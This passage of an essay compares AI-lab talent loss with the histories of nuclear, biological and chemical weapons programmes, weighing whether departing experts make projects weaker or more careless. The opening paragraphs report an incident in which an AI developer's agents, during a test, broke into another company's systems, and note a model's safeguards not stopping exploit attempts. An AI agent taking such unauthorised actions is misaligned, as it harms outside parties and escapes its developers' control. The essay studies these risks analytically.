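The break-in shows that hiring excellent engineers isn't enough to prevent accidents. It is weaker evidence about safety skill, because OpenAI had lost much of that skill two years earlier and nobody outside the company knows whether the people who left would have designed the test differently. It also doesn't show that less talented developers have fewer accidents. This accident became public because the agents attacked another company. If a secretive developer's agents had misbehaved on its own computers, outsiders might never have heard about it.

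Still, an accident like this takes a very capable model. That month, American and British government testers tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. CAISI noted that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable proprietary models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. If a developer with a weaker model had run the test that led to the accident just as carelessly, its agents might have tried to get into Hugging Face and failed.

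## Did losing scientists weaken nuclear weapons programmes or make them careless?

AI companies are too young to show what a large loss of talent does over decades. Nuclear weapons programmes have a longer history, and historians have read many of their files. Germany's programme began six years after the government drove many of the country's scientists out of their posts, and the American programme employed some of them. The Soviet Union could imprison scientists who refused to help, and Iraq and Libya had few specialists to begin with.

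### What the dismissals cost German science

In April 1933 the Nazi government removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. A quarter of all German physics professors had to leave, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). Economists can estimate how much the dismissed scientists had contributed because the government did not select them by the quality of their work, and some departments lost many scientists while others lost none.

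*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the Nazi dismissal of scientists to estimate their value to research, and Allied bombing to estimate the value of buildings and equipment. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), while losing a tenth of its facilities reduced it by only 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. If the effect is proportional, losing a quarter of its scientists would reduce a department's output by about half a standard deviation.

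In a summary for the LSE, Waldinger added that losing star scientists did the most damage, but warned that research now depends much more on expensive equipment. His earlier paper, *Peer effects in science* (2012), found no evidence that the scientists who stayed became less productive when their local colleagues left, even when those colleagues were very eminent. The departments seem to have suffered because they lacked the scientists who had left, and perhaps equally good replacements. But output is a poor measure of how well colleagues catch one another's mistakes, and catching mistakes mattered in the German reactor work.

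Many of the exiles then helped Germany's enemies. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, recounts that two refugees, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, conceived the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of atomic bombs. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls could not join secret radar research because they were enemy aliens. They worked on uranium instead, and in March 1940 explained how a fairly small amount of one form of it, uranium-235, could make a bomb. Jewish-German physicists later formed the core of the group designing the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

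In the race model, this is the worst way for a leading team to lose staff. The exiles also knew how able their former colleagues were and believed the race was close, which gave the Allies a reason to hurry.

### Why Germany never built a bomb

German scientists spent the war trying to build a nuclear reactor. A reactor consists of uranium and a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. If each round of splitting causes at least as many splits in the next, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is "critical". A working reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago made a reactor go critical on 2 December 1942. The Germans built about 20 test reactors, but none went critical.

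One reason was that the physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured how far neutrons travel through graphite before it absorbs them. In January 1941 he got about 35 centimetres instead of the correct 50, probably because the sample was impure, and concluded that graphite could not serve as a moderator. The programme turned to heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly interrupted the supply. Paul Harteck, a chemist on the project, did not believe Bothe's result but could not change the decision. Fermi's group tested 13 types of graphite, and Szilard had pressed manufacturers about impurities.

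The programme was also tiny. Popp and de Klerk estimate that it employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about two million dollars, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945* (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues, 2025) models the last German wartime reactor, which Werner Heisenberg's group built in a former beer cellar. In the simulations, the design was close to the best possible with the materials available, but it needed a wider vessel and almost two and a half times as much heavy water as the Germans had to sustain a chain reaction.

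Some of the shortages resulted from German decisions. Germany shipped home 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Belgium but gave none of it to the reactor scientists. In December 1941 the army told them that their work was justified only if it was certain to have an application soon. The following June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not make a bomb because it could not enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work and little else. In March 1942, by contrast, Roosevelt had said that the American project should be "pushed", with due regard to time.

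Popp and de Klerk think low priority and errors cannot explain everything. They think Heisenberg and the army held back on purpose so that nobody would order them to build a bomb. They point out that almost every odd decision delayed the work. In 1940, for example, Harteck wanted enough uranium for a large experiment that used dry ice as the moderator, but got 185 kilograms. Two years later, Heisenberg turned down Speer's offer to build cyclotrons, the machines needed to study plutonium.

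There are good reasons to doubt that German scientists deliberately slowed their bomb project. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's history of the project, Reed (2025) notes that the captured scientists began telling a story of principled restraint after they heard about Hiroshima. The group was also small and divided, with little political support, so it would have made slow progress even if nobody had intended it. Its members worked at 22 institutes in 12 cities, mistrusted one another's politics and feared punishment if they promised a bomb and failed. The historian Michael Neufeld says that Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, demonstrates that Germany never had the resources to build a bomb.

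Priorities and resources therefore explain the failure better than the dismissals do. Popp and de Klerk argue that the project never required more than the remaining scientists could do. But governments set priorities partly on the advice of scientists. Frisch and Peierls's work led to a British report in July 1941 that described how a bomb would work and estimated how much uranium it needed, and the report influenced Washington. No German scientist seems to have done that calculation properly, and Heisenberg got it badly wrong when he tried it in captivity in 1945. If Peierls had still been working in Germany, and willing to help, Speer might have received different advice.

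### How careful were the German experiments?

Heisenberg's experiments at Leipzig had a staff of three: the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife Klara, who was a lawyer, and a technician. In December 1941 their uranium powder caught fire and destroyed the aluminium sphere that held it. They kept using powder, and on 23 June 1942 hydrogen formed in the next pile and exploded. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped injury, and they lost the heavy water and uranium. Döpel recommended solid uranium for future piles only after this second accident.

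A worse danger came from an error in the theory. None of the German piles had control rods, which absorb neutrons and can stop a reaction. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle by itself at about 800°C, because hot uranium captures more neutrons while they are slowing down. But in a reactor, neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, so the Germans could not rely on this effect. Heisenberg made the mistake in 1939, and nobody corrected it during the war. Popp and de Klerk blame his lack of interest in reactors and a reputation so great that colleagues did not question him.

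The pile in the beer cellar at Haigerloch had only one emergency control, a lump of cadmium that someone could throw in. Fermi's first reactor had ten slots for cadmium-covered rods, any one of which could stop the reaction, plus two safety rods that released automatically and another rod that adjusted itself. As the pile grew, Fermi's team measured its activity every day and predicted the layer at which it would go critical. They also took risks by building it without shielding or cooling on a squash court in a large city. But they ran it at half a watt on the first day and soon rebuilt it in a forest behind five feet of concrete.

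Popp and de Klerk defend the Germans by arguing that they never meant to reach criticality and so needed no control rods. They add that if the reactor had gone critical, anyone conducting the experiment would have died. That intention provided little safety at Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's group pumped in heavy water while watching the neutron count rise. According to the simulation by Wiesenmüller and colleagues, each round of splitting would have produced about 95 per cent as many neutrons as the round before. A shortage of heavy water kept the reactor from going critical, which protected the scientists from their mistake of working without control rods.

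Losing scientists seems to have made the German project both weaker and more careless, but Heisenberg, who made the worst safety error, was Germany's most famous physicist, not a mediocre replacement. He lacked a colleague of equal standing who would check the theory. The dismissals had removed some of the obvious candidates, and secrecy made it harder for the others to see the work.

### The Manhattan Project's best people

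The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, was less safe than one might expect given its skilled staff. Its scientists did foresee some dangers early. In 1942 Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others did the calculations that ruled it out. The reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had safety rods that would fall into place in a power cut, and hoppers of neutron-absorbing steel balls in case the rods failed.

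Yet two Los Alamos physicists died after experiments with the same ball of plutonium. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around it to reflect neutrons back inside. One brick slipped onto the plutonium, which briefly went critical. IFLScience's *The Demon Core Accident* reports that Daghlian died about three weeks later and that the laboratory tightened its rules.

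Nine months after that accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment. He was one of the laboratory's most experienced people at this work and had helped assemble the core of the first bomb. He was lowering a beryllium shell over the plutonium, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open, when the screwdriver slipped. According to the history site Damn Interesting, a device that raised the shell from below would have let it fall away harmlessly. Slotin had also left out two safety spacers designed after Daghlian's death. He died on 30 May 1946, according to *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* in Canada's History.

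Slotin knew what would happen if the shell closed. He had the skill to work safely but didn't use it, perhaps because he had done the experiment many times without trouble. Wartime pressure doesn't excuse either accident, because Japan had announced its surrender before the first, Daghlian's. Los Alamos afterwards switched from doing such experiments by hand to running them by remote control, so safety no longer depended on someone keeping their hand steady.

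*Criticality Accidents*, a copy of an official tally, lists 26 uncontrolled nuclear chain reactions in the US Atomic Energy Commission's own operations over 28 years, and six people died in them. Six deaths is a small number for a programme of that size, but the tally leaves out the slower harm from fallout and waste.

### What happened when Rotblat left

Very few scientists refused to join the Manhattan Project or left it for moral reasons. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain how uranium atoms split, refused an invitation to join. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. By the end of the year he had learned that Germany was not building one, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

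Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the work. Los Alamos employed thousands of people, many of whom could do the kind of experiments he had been doing, and it tested the first bomb about seven months after he left. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that it was false, but agreed to tell colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not set an example for them.

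Scientists who stayed and objected had no more success than those who left. In June 1945 James Franck, who had resigned from Göttingen in protest at the 1933 dismissals, led a committee in Chicago that advised against a surprise attack on Japan. Seventy scientists signed a petition by Szilard the following month, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. These protests were about how the government would use the bomb, so they provide little evidence about how conscience affects accidents. They do show that a project can employ many conscientious people and still ignore them once it no longer depends on their consent.

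### The Soviet programme and Mayak

The Soviet Union combined elite scientists with coercion. Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist, directed the research, and Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, oversaw the programme. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin had made it a top priority. Spies account for some of that speed, as the bomb copied an American design, and Reed describes the first Soviet reactor as a copy of a test reactor at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington state.

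The Soviet programme also survived the loss of Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most distinguished physicists. In 1945 he complained to Stalin that Beria had no respect for scientists, and asked to leave. Stalin agreed. Kapitsa lost his institute the next year, and Kurchatov finished the bomb without him.

Even under Stalin, there were limits to how far the state coerced physicists. In 1949 the authorities cancelled a conference that was expected to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics, reportedly because physicists warned that the bomb depended on both. Scientists on the bomb project lived in fear, but the state let them do physics properly and gave them whatever they asked for.

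This success came with serious harm to the people who made the plutonium. They worked at a secret complex in the southern Urals, now called Mayak, which prisoners had helped to build. In early 1949 corrosion forced the staff to empty the first reactor. Uranium was scarce, so they sorted the radioactive fuel for reuse instead of waiting for a fresh supply. Efim Slavsky, then the plant's chief engineer, later recalled that Kurchatov examined fuel himself and would have received a fatal dose if he had stayed much longer. In the following years, doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand workers.

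Between 1949 and 1951 the plant also poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking water. On 29 September 1957, a tank of waste exploded after its cooling system failed. The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted over the surrounding country. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people, many of them months later.

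A shortage of talent cannot explain this record, since Kurchatov's team included some of the best physicists in the world. They knew radiation was dangerous, and Kurchatov exposed himself to it along with the workers. Stalin wanted plutonium as fast as possible, and the people in danger could not refuse or find out what was in their river. Coercion can make a project both fast and harmful, because it removes the objections that would have slowed the work.

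Hanford complicates that explanation. It also contaminated its surroundings, although its workers were free to leave and its reactors stood on a remote site. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released at least 200 million curies over the years. Hanford's workers suffered much less from acute exposure than Mayak's did in that plant's first years. But even with free recruitment at Hanford, secrecy kept the neighbours of both plants from knowing what they were breathing and drinking.

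### Why later programmes were slower

In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would find it easy to make nuclear bombs. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), shows that building a bomb became harder. All seven states that set out to build one before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they had taken about 17 years. Iran's outcome was still uncertain.

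Hymans blames management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to work for years with "the proper mix of passion and meticulousness", which they will do if leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, nothing stops a ruler from setting impossible deadlines, promoting loyal people over competent ones or punishing those who bring bad news, and the project suffers. Yugoslavia's President Tito, for example, personally ordered a bomb project in 1974 that failed. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, agrees that organisation and management are probably decisive.

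The early and late groups also differ in other ways. The first seven states included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had far stronger science than Libya or Syria. Later projects also faced export controls, diplomatic pressure and, in Iraq and Syria, Israeli air strikes. Hymans replies that most of the later states, unlike the pioneers, already had experience with a research reactor when they began, and that treaties, alliances and money cannot explain the pattern. With only 17 cases, nobody can separate these causes cleanly. The Soviet case does suggest, though, that success depends on whether scientists can do their jobs properly, not on whether they are politically free.

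Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) examines Iraq and Libya using interviews with their scientists and officials. Iraq wasted some of its scarce talent. In 1979 it jailed Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior nuclear scientist who has said he refused to work on a bomb. He kept refusing and spent more than a decade in prison. Iraq also jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, after he protested. The regime released Jafar after about 20 months to run its uranium-enrichment work, and he built the programme's most important technology.

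That technology was slow to produce anything. Braut-Hegghammer describes a regime that could frighten its scientists but not judge their work, which let them overpromise and hide delays. The programme made faster progress after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law reorganised it in the late 1980s, until the Gulf War stopped it in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq came close to success, whereas Hymans calls its effort fruitless, but they agree that the state's treatment of its scientists delayed the programme by years.

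Libya had plenty of money but too few scientists and engineers. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled many of the ordinary institutions that might have trained and managed them, and in 1983 the United States barred Libyans from studying nuclear science at its universities. Libya tried to make up for the shortage by ordering uranium-enrichment centrifuges and bomb drawings from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, but it never got a working enrichment plant. Many of the parts were still in their boxes when Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, 33 years after Hymans says it began.

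Libya is the strongest case for the prediction that keeping talent away makes a project weaker. It lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by working with others, and no supplier could provide that. In Marshall's terms, Libya fell below the critical mass.

### Why the accident records mislead

The harm a programme caused is a poor measure of how careful it was. Libya's programme, the weakest, caused no nuclear disaster while Mayak caused several, but Libya had little dangerous material to mishandle. Evidence about designs and habits suggests that weaker programmes were less careful. In 1992 a UN weapons inspector told Gary Milhollin, a proliferation researcher, that he would not want to be nearby if a bomb built to Iraq's design fell off a desk. The design held so much uranium that the bomb would always have been close to going off. Haigerloch's lump of cadmium is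 similar evidence of carelessness.

The weaker programmes probably took more risk with each dangerous object but had far fewer of them. For Germany and Libya at least, the lower chance of success reduced each project's danger more than the higher chance of accident raised it. Iraq might have been an exception if it had finished a few unstable bombs. The capable programmes did more damage in total, even excluding their governments' deliberate use of the weapons.

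These histories provide much less evidence about what happens when scientists leave for reasons of conscience. Germany dismissed scientists for their ancestry and politics, not their scruples, and the Manhattan Project lost too few objectors for anyone to notice a difference. The cases of Rotblat and Kapitsa show that a large, well-funded programme can replace one talented person, whatever his reasons for leaving, but not what would have happened if half of Los Alamos had left with Rotblat.

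Secrecy also distorts the comparison. The United States eventually published a count of its criticality accidents, while the outside world heard little about the 1957 explosion until Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in 1976. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

Secrecy can also cause accidents that skilled people would otherwise prevent. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in *Los Alamos from Below* that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for, so they had no reason to keep the containers apart. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, spotted the danger. Feynman was then sent to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew what they were handling. The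 army needed Los Alamos too much to refuse, so it agreed, accepting the delay and the loss of secrecy in the middle of a war.

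## What do biological and chemical weapons programmes show?

Workers at Oak Ridge learned what they were handling because Los Alamos insisted on it. Biological weapons programmes have seldom been so open with their staff. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, so any government that still wanted them had to hide the work. Four secret programmes had very different workforces. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people, many of them scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made biological and chemical weapons, relied on a handful of young graduates. Iraq and South Africa tended to pick people for their loyalty.

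### What written instructions leave out

Libya could not buy tacit knowledge for its nuclear programme, and such knowledge matters at least as much in biology, because the material is alive and can change or die. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in the article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that gathering the right experts and documents is not enough to make a weapon, because whether the experts can use what they know depends on how managers organise them and whether they can talk to one another. Her 2014 book of the same name expands the article and draws on interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book at length in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which includes her reply.

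The book describes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could explain the first kind, but they usually don't notice that they need to until they work beside somebody who lacks it. The second kind is too complex or unconscious to explain, and newcomers absorb it over years of working with people who have it. In 2012, for example, the journal *Science* published an eight-page article about a bird flu experiment, and some officials feared that terrorists could repeat the work by reading it. The team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and another four carrying it out.

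An organisation can lose the ability to make something it invented. In the early 2000s the American government tried to resume making a foam it had once produced for its Trident missile warheads. Many of the specialists had retired since the Cold War, and the attempt ran into delays and rising costs.

This means that losing people harms a project more than a ranking of individuals would suggest. If the 11 people the small team lost in the earlier example had worked together for a decade, equally gifted replacements who were new to each other might need years to catch up. A group of teammates who resign together could therefore damage a project more than the same number of people leaving from different teams.

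Experts can also fail when they aren't working in fear. American biological weapons scientists had far more freedom than Soviet ones, but officials kept reorganising their programme and gave it low priority. It had no one like General Leslie Groves, who secured money and political support for the Manhattan Project. After almost three decades, the Americans could research, produce and test biological weapons but had none that suited the armed forces.

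### Soviet scientists and the Sverdlovsk accident

The Soviet Union wasted a head start of about 20 years over the United States in biological weapons. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko led a campaign against genetics that deprived the country of many of its competent biologists. By the 1960s the two countries' programmes had achieved about the same amount.

After signing the 1972 treaty, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. Much of the growth was in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation and gave its scientists better pay and supplies than most Soviet institutes could. The Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. But in 20 years of trying, it never made weapons from genetically engineered microbes, despite the people and money it devoted to them.

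Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the way the state ran the work. The KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every facility. Rival institutes were far apart, and secrecy kept a success at one from spreading to the others. Managers cared so much about following the "correct" procedures that some scientists faked their results. The limited progress came largely from a few directors and politicians who protected their teams from these conditions.

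Hymans, whose study of nuclear programmes also blamed bad management, wondered in a review for Eden and colleagues how such a badly run Soviet organisation had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and confusion had helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow, whereas Iraq's much smaller group could not hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, with political officers in every building. Hymans's idea is hard to test because the Soviet Union also had a much longer tradition of research in the relevant sciences than Iraq.

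In April 1979 anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory was not run by Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before people fell ill.

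According to PBS Frontline, Kanatjan Alibekov, the former second in command at Biopreparat, said that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. He was describing another organisation's accident, so some of the details may be wrong. If he is right, the cause was a lapse in routine maintenance, which more talented scientists would not have prevented.

Secrecy then made the accident worse. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and doctors who knew might have saved more patients, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The laboratory stood beside a large city, but luckily the wind blew most of the spores away from it. Alibekov thought that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown the other way, while Hymans put it at tens of thousands, though both numbers are guesses.

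Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not count what escaped as a weapon. The military was still developing it, and Soviet scientists didn't finish working out how to produce it until the early 1980s, at another site. Hymans found this alarming because it means the programme nearly killed tens of thousands of Soviet citizens years before it had the battlefield weapon it was meant to produce. An army needs a weapon that it can aim and that spares its own troops, but an accident can kill people without meeting either requirement. A shortage of skill could therefore keep a project from its goal for years after it has become dangerous to its neighbours.

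### Aum Shinrikyo's graduates

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of amateurs who kept working on biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, draws much of its account from interviews with imprisoned members, some of them awaiting execution.

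The cult's scientific leaders were well educated, but mostly not in the subjects their weapons work required. Hideo Murai, its minister of science and technology, had studied astrophysics and done research at a steel company. Kiyohide Hayakawa, its purchasing agent, had trained in landscape engineering. Tomomasa Nakagawa had been a doctor for about a year. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had the most relevant background, having researched viruses as a graduate student. But the cult wanted to use bacteria, and he put a physicist in charge of producing them.

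In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek concludes that Endo lacked the tacit knowledge to work with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said when he presented the study that such work takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's biological attacks from 1990 onwards are not known to have harmed anyone. One member slipped into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

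The cult's chemical work went better, and Masami Tsuchiya, who worked on it, had a master's degree in chemistry. This fits the idea that the right training matters, though Danzig and colleagues also think biological weapons are harder for such a group to make.

Poor organisation made the shortage of skill worse. The leaders did most of the work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people who could have helped. The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, and those around him controlled the money but could not judge the science. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that subordinates exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and took their weapons facilities apart. The cult also lost know-how when it moved work from Tokyo to the countryside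 near Mount Fuji.

The programme also endangered the cult's own members. Villagers near the main compound once saw people in laboratory coats and masks run out of a building where an experiment had gone wrong. During a failed attempt to kill the leader of a rival religion, sarin badly poisoned one of the attackers, Tomomitsu Niimi. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult had repeated accidents, none of which led it to stop.

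Bystanders suffered more. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill a group of judges. According to Fox News, the wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died. Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the number of injured at about 140. This was misuse, but the attackers' lack of control over the gas determined who died. A more competent team might have killed the judges and spared the neighbours, or it might have killed them all.

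The cult's chemical plant gives a better idea of what more skill would have meant. The cult designed it to make sarin in quantities closer to an army's needs than a terrorist group's, but could not get it working. In autumn 1994 the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to help. All the sarin it used was made on a smaller scale in a laboratory. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that the cult would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He may have been boasting or mistaken, but the failure to hire the engineers probably saved a great many lives. It is unclear whether they refused on principle or the cult just failed to find the right people.

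### Why scruples did not keep people out of the cult

The adverse-selection argument depends on conscientious people knowing what they would be joining. Aum's future weapons makers joined what looked like a yoga and meditation group, several of them after religious experiences they wanted to understand. They had given up their jobs, savings and families before anyone asked them to hurt people.

After that, the cult dealt with members' moral doubts as they arose. In February 1989 senior members strangled a man who wanted to leave and knew about an earlier death they had covered up. That November, members murdered a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and baby son. Nakagawa took part and became depressed. Asahara had him locked up for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with a video of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said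 that he came out trusting Asahara, and that unfortunately no later violence had troubled him.

Asahara also assigned crimes to groups. One member, Toshihiro Ouchi, said at his trial that each person assumed somebody else would object if they were doing something wrong. By the time the leaders turned from ordinary weapons to germs and nerve gas, nobody was openly resisting. Bleek adds that lower-ranking members worked in the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

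Conscientious people joined this project, and it still became reckless. An ordinary employer cannot imprison or kill its critics, so an engineer with doubts at an AI company is far more likely to be heard than Nakagawa was. But sharing responsibility for a decision and keeping junior staff ignorant of its purpose also occur outside cults.

### Fear in Iraq and freedom in South Africa

Iraq began its biological programme with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq filled some bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not count these as working weapons, because she requires proof that a weapon could cause mass casualties. She attributes the failure to the staff's lack of expertise and to violent interference, secrecy and constant interruptions.

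Fear also made the staff hide a hazard. In 1991 the team led by Rihab Taha, a microbiologist, dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. They had deactivated it first, but they were too frightened to tell him. According to Fox News (2005), Taha still said nothing in early 2003, when UN inspectors wanted to know where Iraq's missing anthrax had gone and an American invasion was approaching. Her silence strengthened the suspicion that Iraq was keeping the weapons. The United States had other reasons for invading, so an honest answer might not have prevented the invasion. But Taha withheld a fact that could have helped her country because telling Saddam was too dangerous.

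South Africa's scientists worked under the opposite conditions. From 1981 to 1993 the apartheid government ran Project Coast, a chemical and biological programme. The government wanted new crowd-control agents, poisons to kill its opponents, and protective equipment for its soldiers in Angola. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Programme 1981-1995*, describes how one army doctor, Wouter Basson, drove the whole programme. He reported to a committee of senior officers who did little to supervise the science or the spending.

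Project Coast was scientifically weak. A reviewer in Eden and colleagues lists corruption, favouritism and a lack of expertise among its problems, and it never got as far as building biological weapons for mass use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Basson used his freedom to enrich himself at the programme's expense, though a South African court acquitted him in 2002 of all the criminal charges against him, including fraud and murder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the programme refutes the theory that scientists do good work if their rulers leave them alone.

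Whether the project failed depends on what one thinks it was for. Hymans points out that its main task was to supply weapons for assassinations, and that death squads used them extensively. He argues that the government would have set the programme up differently if it had wanted weapons of mass destruction. Mediocre scientists were good enough to supply assassins, so keeping the best people out of a project limits the harm only if the harm is difficult to do.

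### Did the weaker programmes do less harm?

Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, and neither Iraq nor South Africa used germs to kill large numbers of people. In all three cases, the project's weakness seems to have reduced the worst deliberate harm, even though the projects treated people around them carelessly.

Large, expert programmes did not have safe records. The Sverdlovsk accident killed about three times as many people as Aum's attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined, while the Soviet Union has no confirmed wartime killings with the anthrax it was developing. The programme's skill did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk when a filter was missing, and it made the accident possible, because a less able programme would not have had such lethal spores to release.

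The comparison provides little evidence about how often accidents happen. Aum had many accidents in a few years with a small staff, while the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people for decades. The cult was probably far more dangerous per worker, which fits the pattern of the weaker nuclear programmes.

Failure may not last, however. Danzig compared groups like Aum to someone playing Russian roulette, who can pull the trigger several times before reaching a loaded chamber. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about how easy biological weapons were to make had been a trick to waste his time. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, half seriously proposed letting hostile groups do exactly that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the weapons are difficult but possible, and that leaving a group undisturbed gives it the stable conditions it needs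 to learn. Aum supports her answer, since the people who failed with bacteria went on to kill with sarin. (AI may now offer such groups some of the expertise that Aum lacked.)

She would rather disrupt the learning, for example through inspections and police raids. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research to keep them from selling their skills abroad. But moving a whole team into a new laboratory also preserves its tacit knowledge, and a government could later put the team back to work on weapons. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, notes that researchers still don't understand well how such knowledge travels when scientists leave.

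### What outsiders never found out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book is based on these four programmes and the American one. The five differed in almost every respect, including funding, purpose, decade and whether anyone was trying to stop them. None lost a large part of its staff to conscientious refusal. Stalin's purges and Iraq's preference for party members removed skilled people, but for political reasons, as happened in Nazi Germany.

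Even these cases came to light largely by luck. American intelligence re-examined satellite images from the previous spring only after Western newspapers had reported the Sverdlovsk outbreak, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. It then found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. Meselson and colleagues published their evidence 15 years after the accident. Rappert and Gould, in *Verification and Transparency*, say that questions about Project Coast remain, although South Africa held both a truth commission and a criminal trial. In Japan, the police concentrated on the sarin attacks they could prosecute, and Endo would not talk to Danzig and colleagues.

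The gaps probably bias the evidence, and may make secrecy look more damaging to good work than it is. Outsiders hear about a secret programme when it has an accident, somebody defects or the government behind it falls. A well-run programme whose staff trusted one another and rarely made mistakes would be the hardest to detect.

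## Who does the work when respected scientists and professions stay away?

Hardly anyone left the weapons programmes over conscience, so we cannot learn from their history what happens when most of a profession refuses to take part. Four other activities come closer to that situation, and in all four somebody went ahead anyway. Leading scientists agree that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Opposition stopped Harvard researchers from releasing particles into the stratosphere. Medical associations tell their members not to help carry out executions, and the FBI limited its part in the CIA's interrogations after 2001.

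### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. No journal published the work, but a source leaked the manuscript, and four specialists criticized it in detail for MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019).

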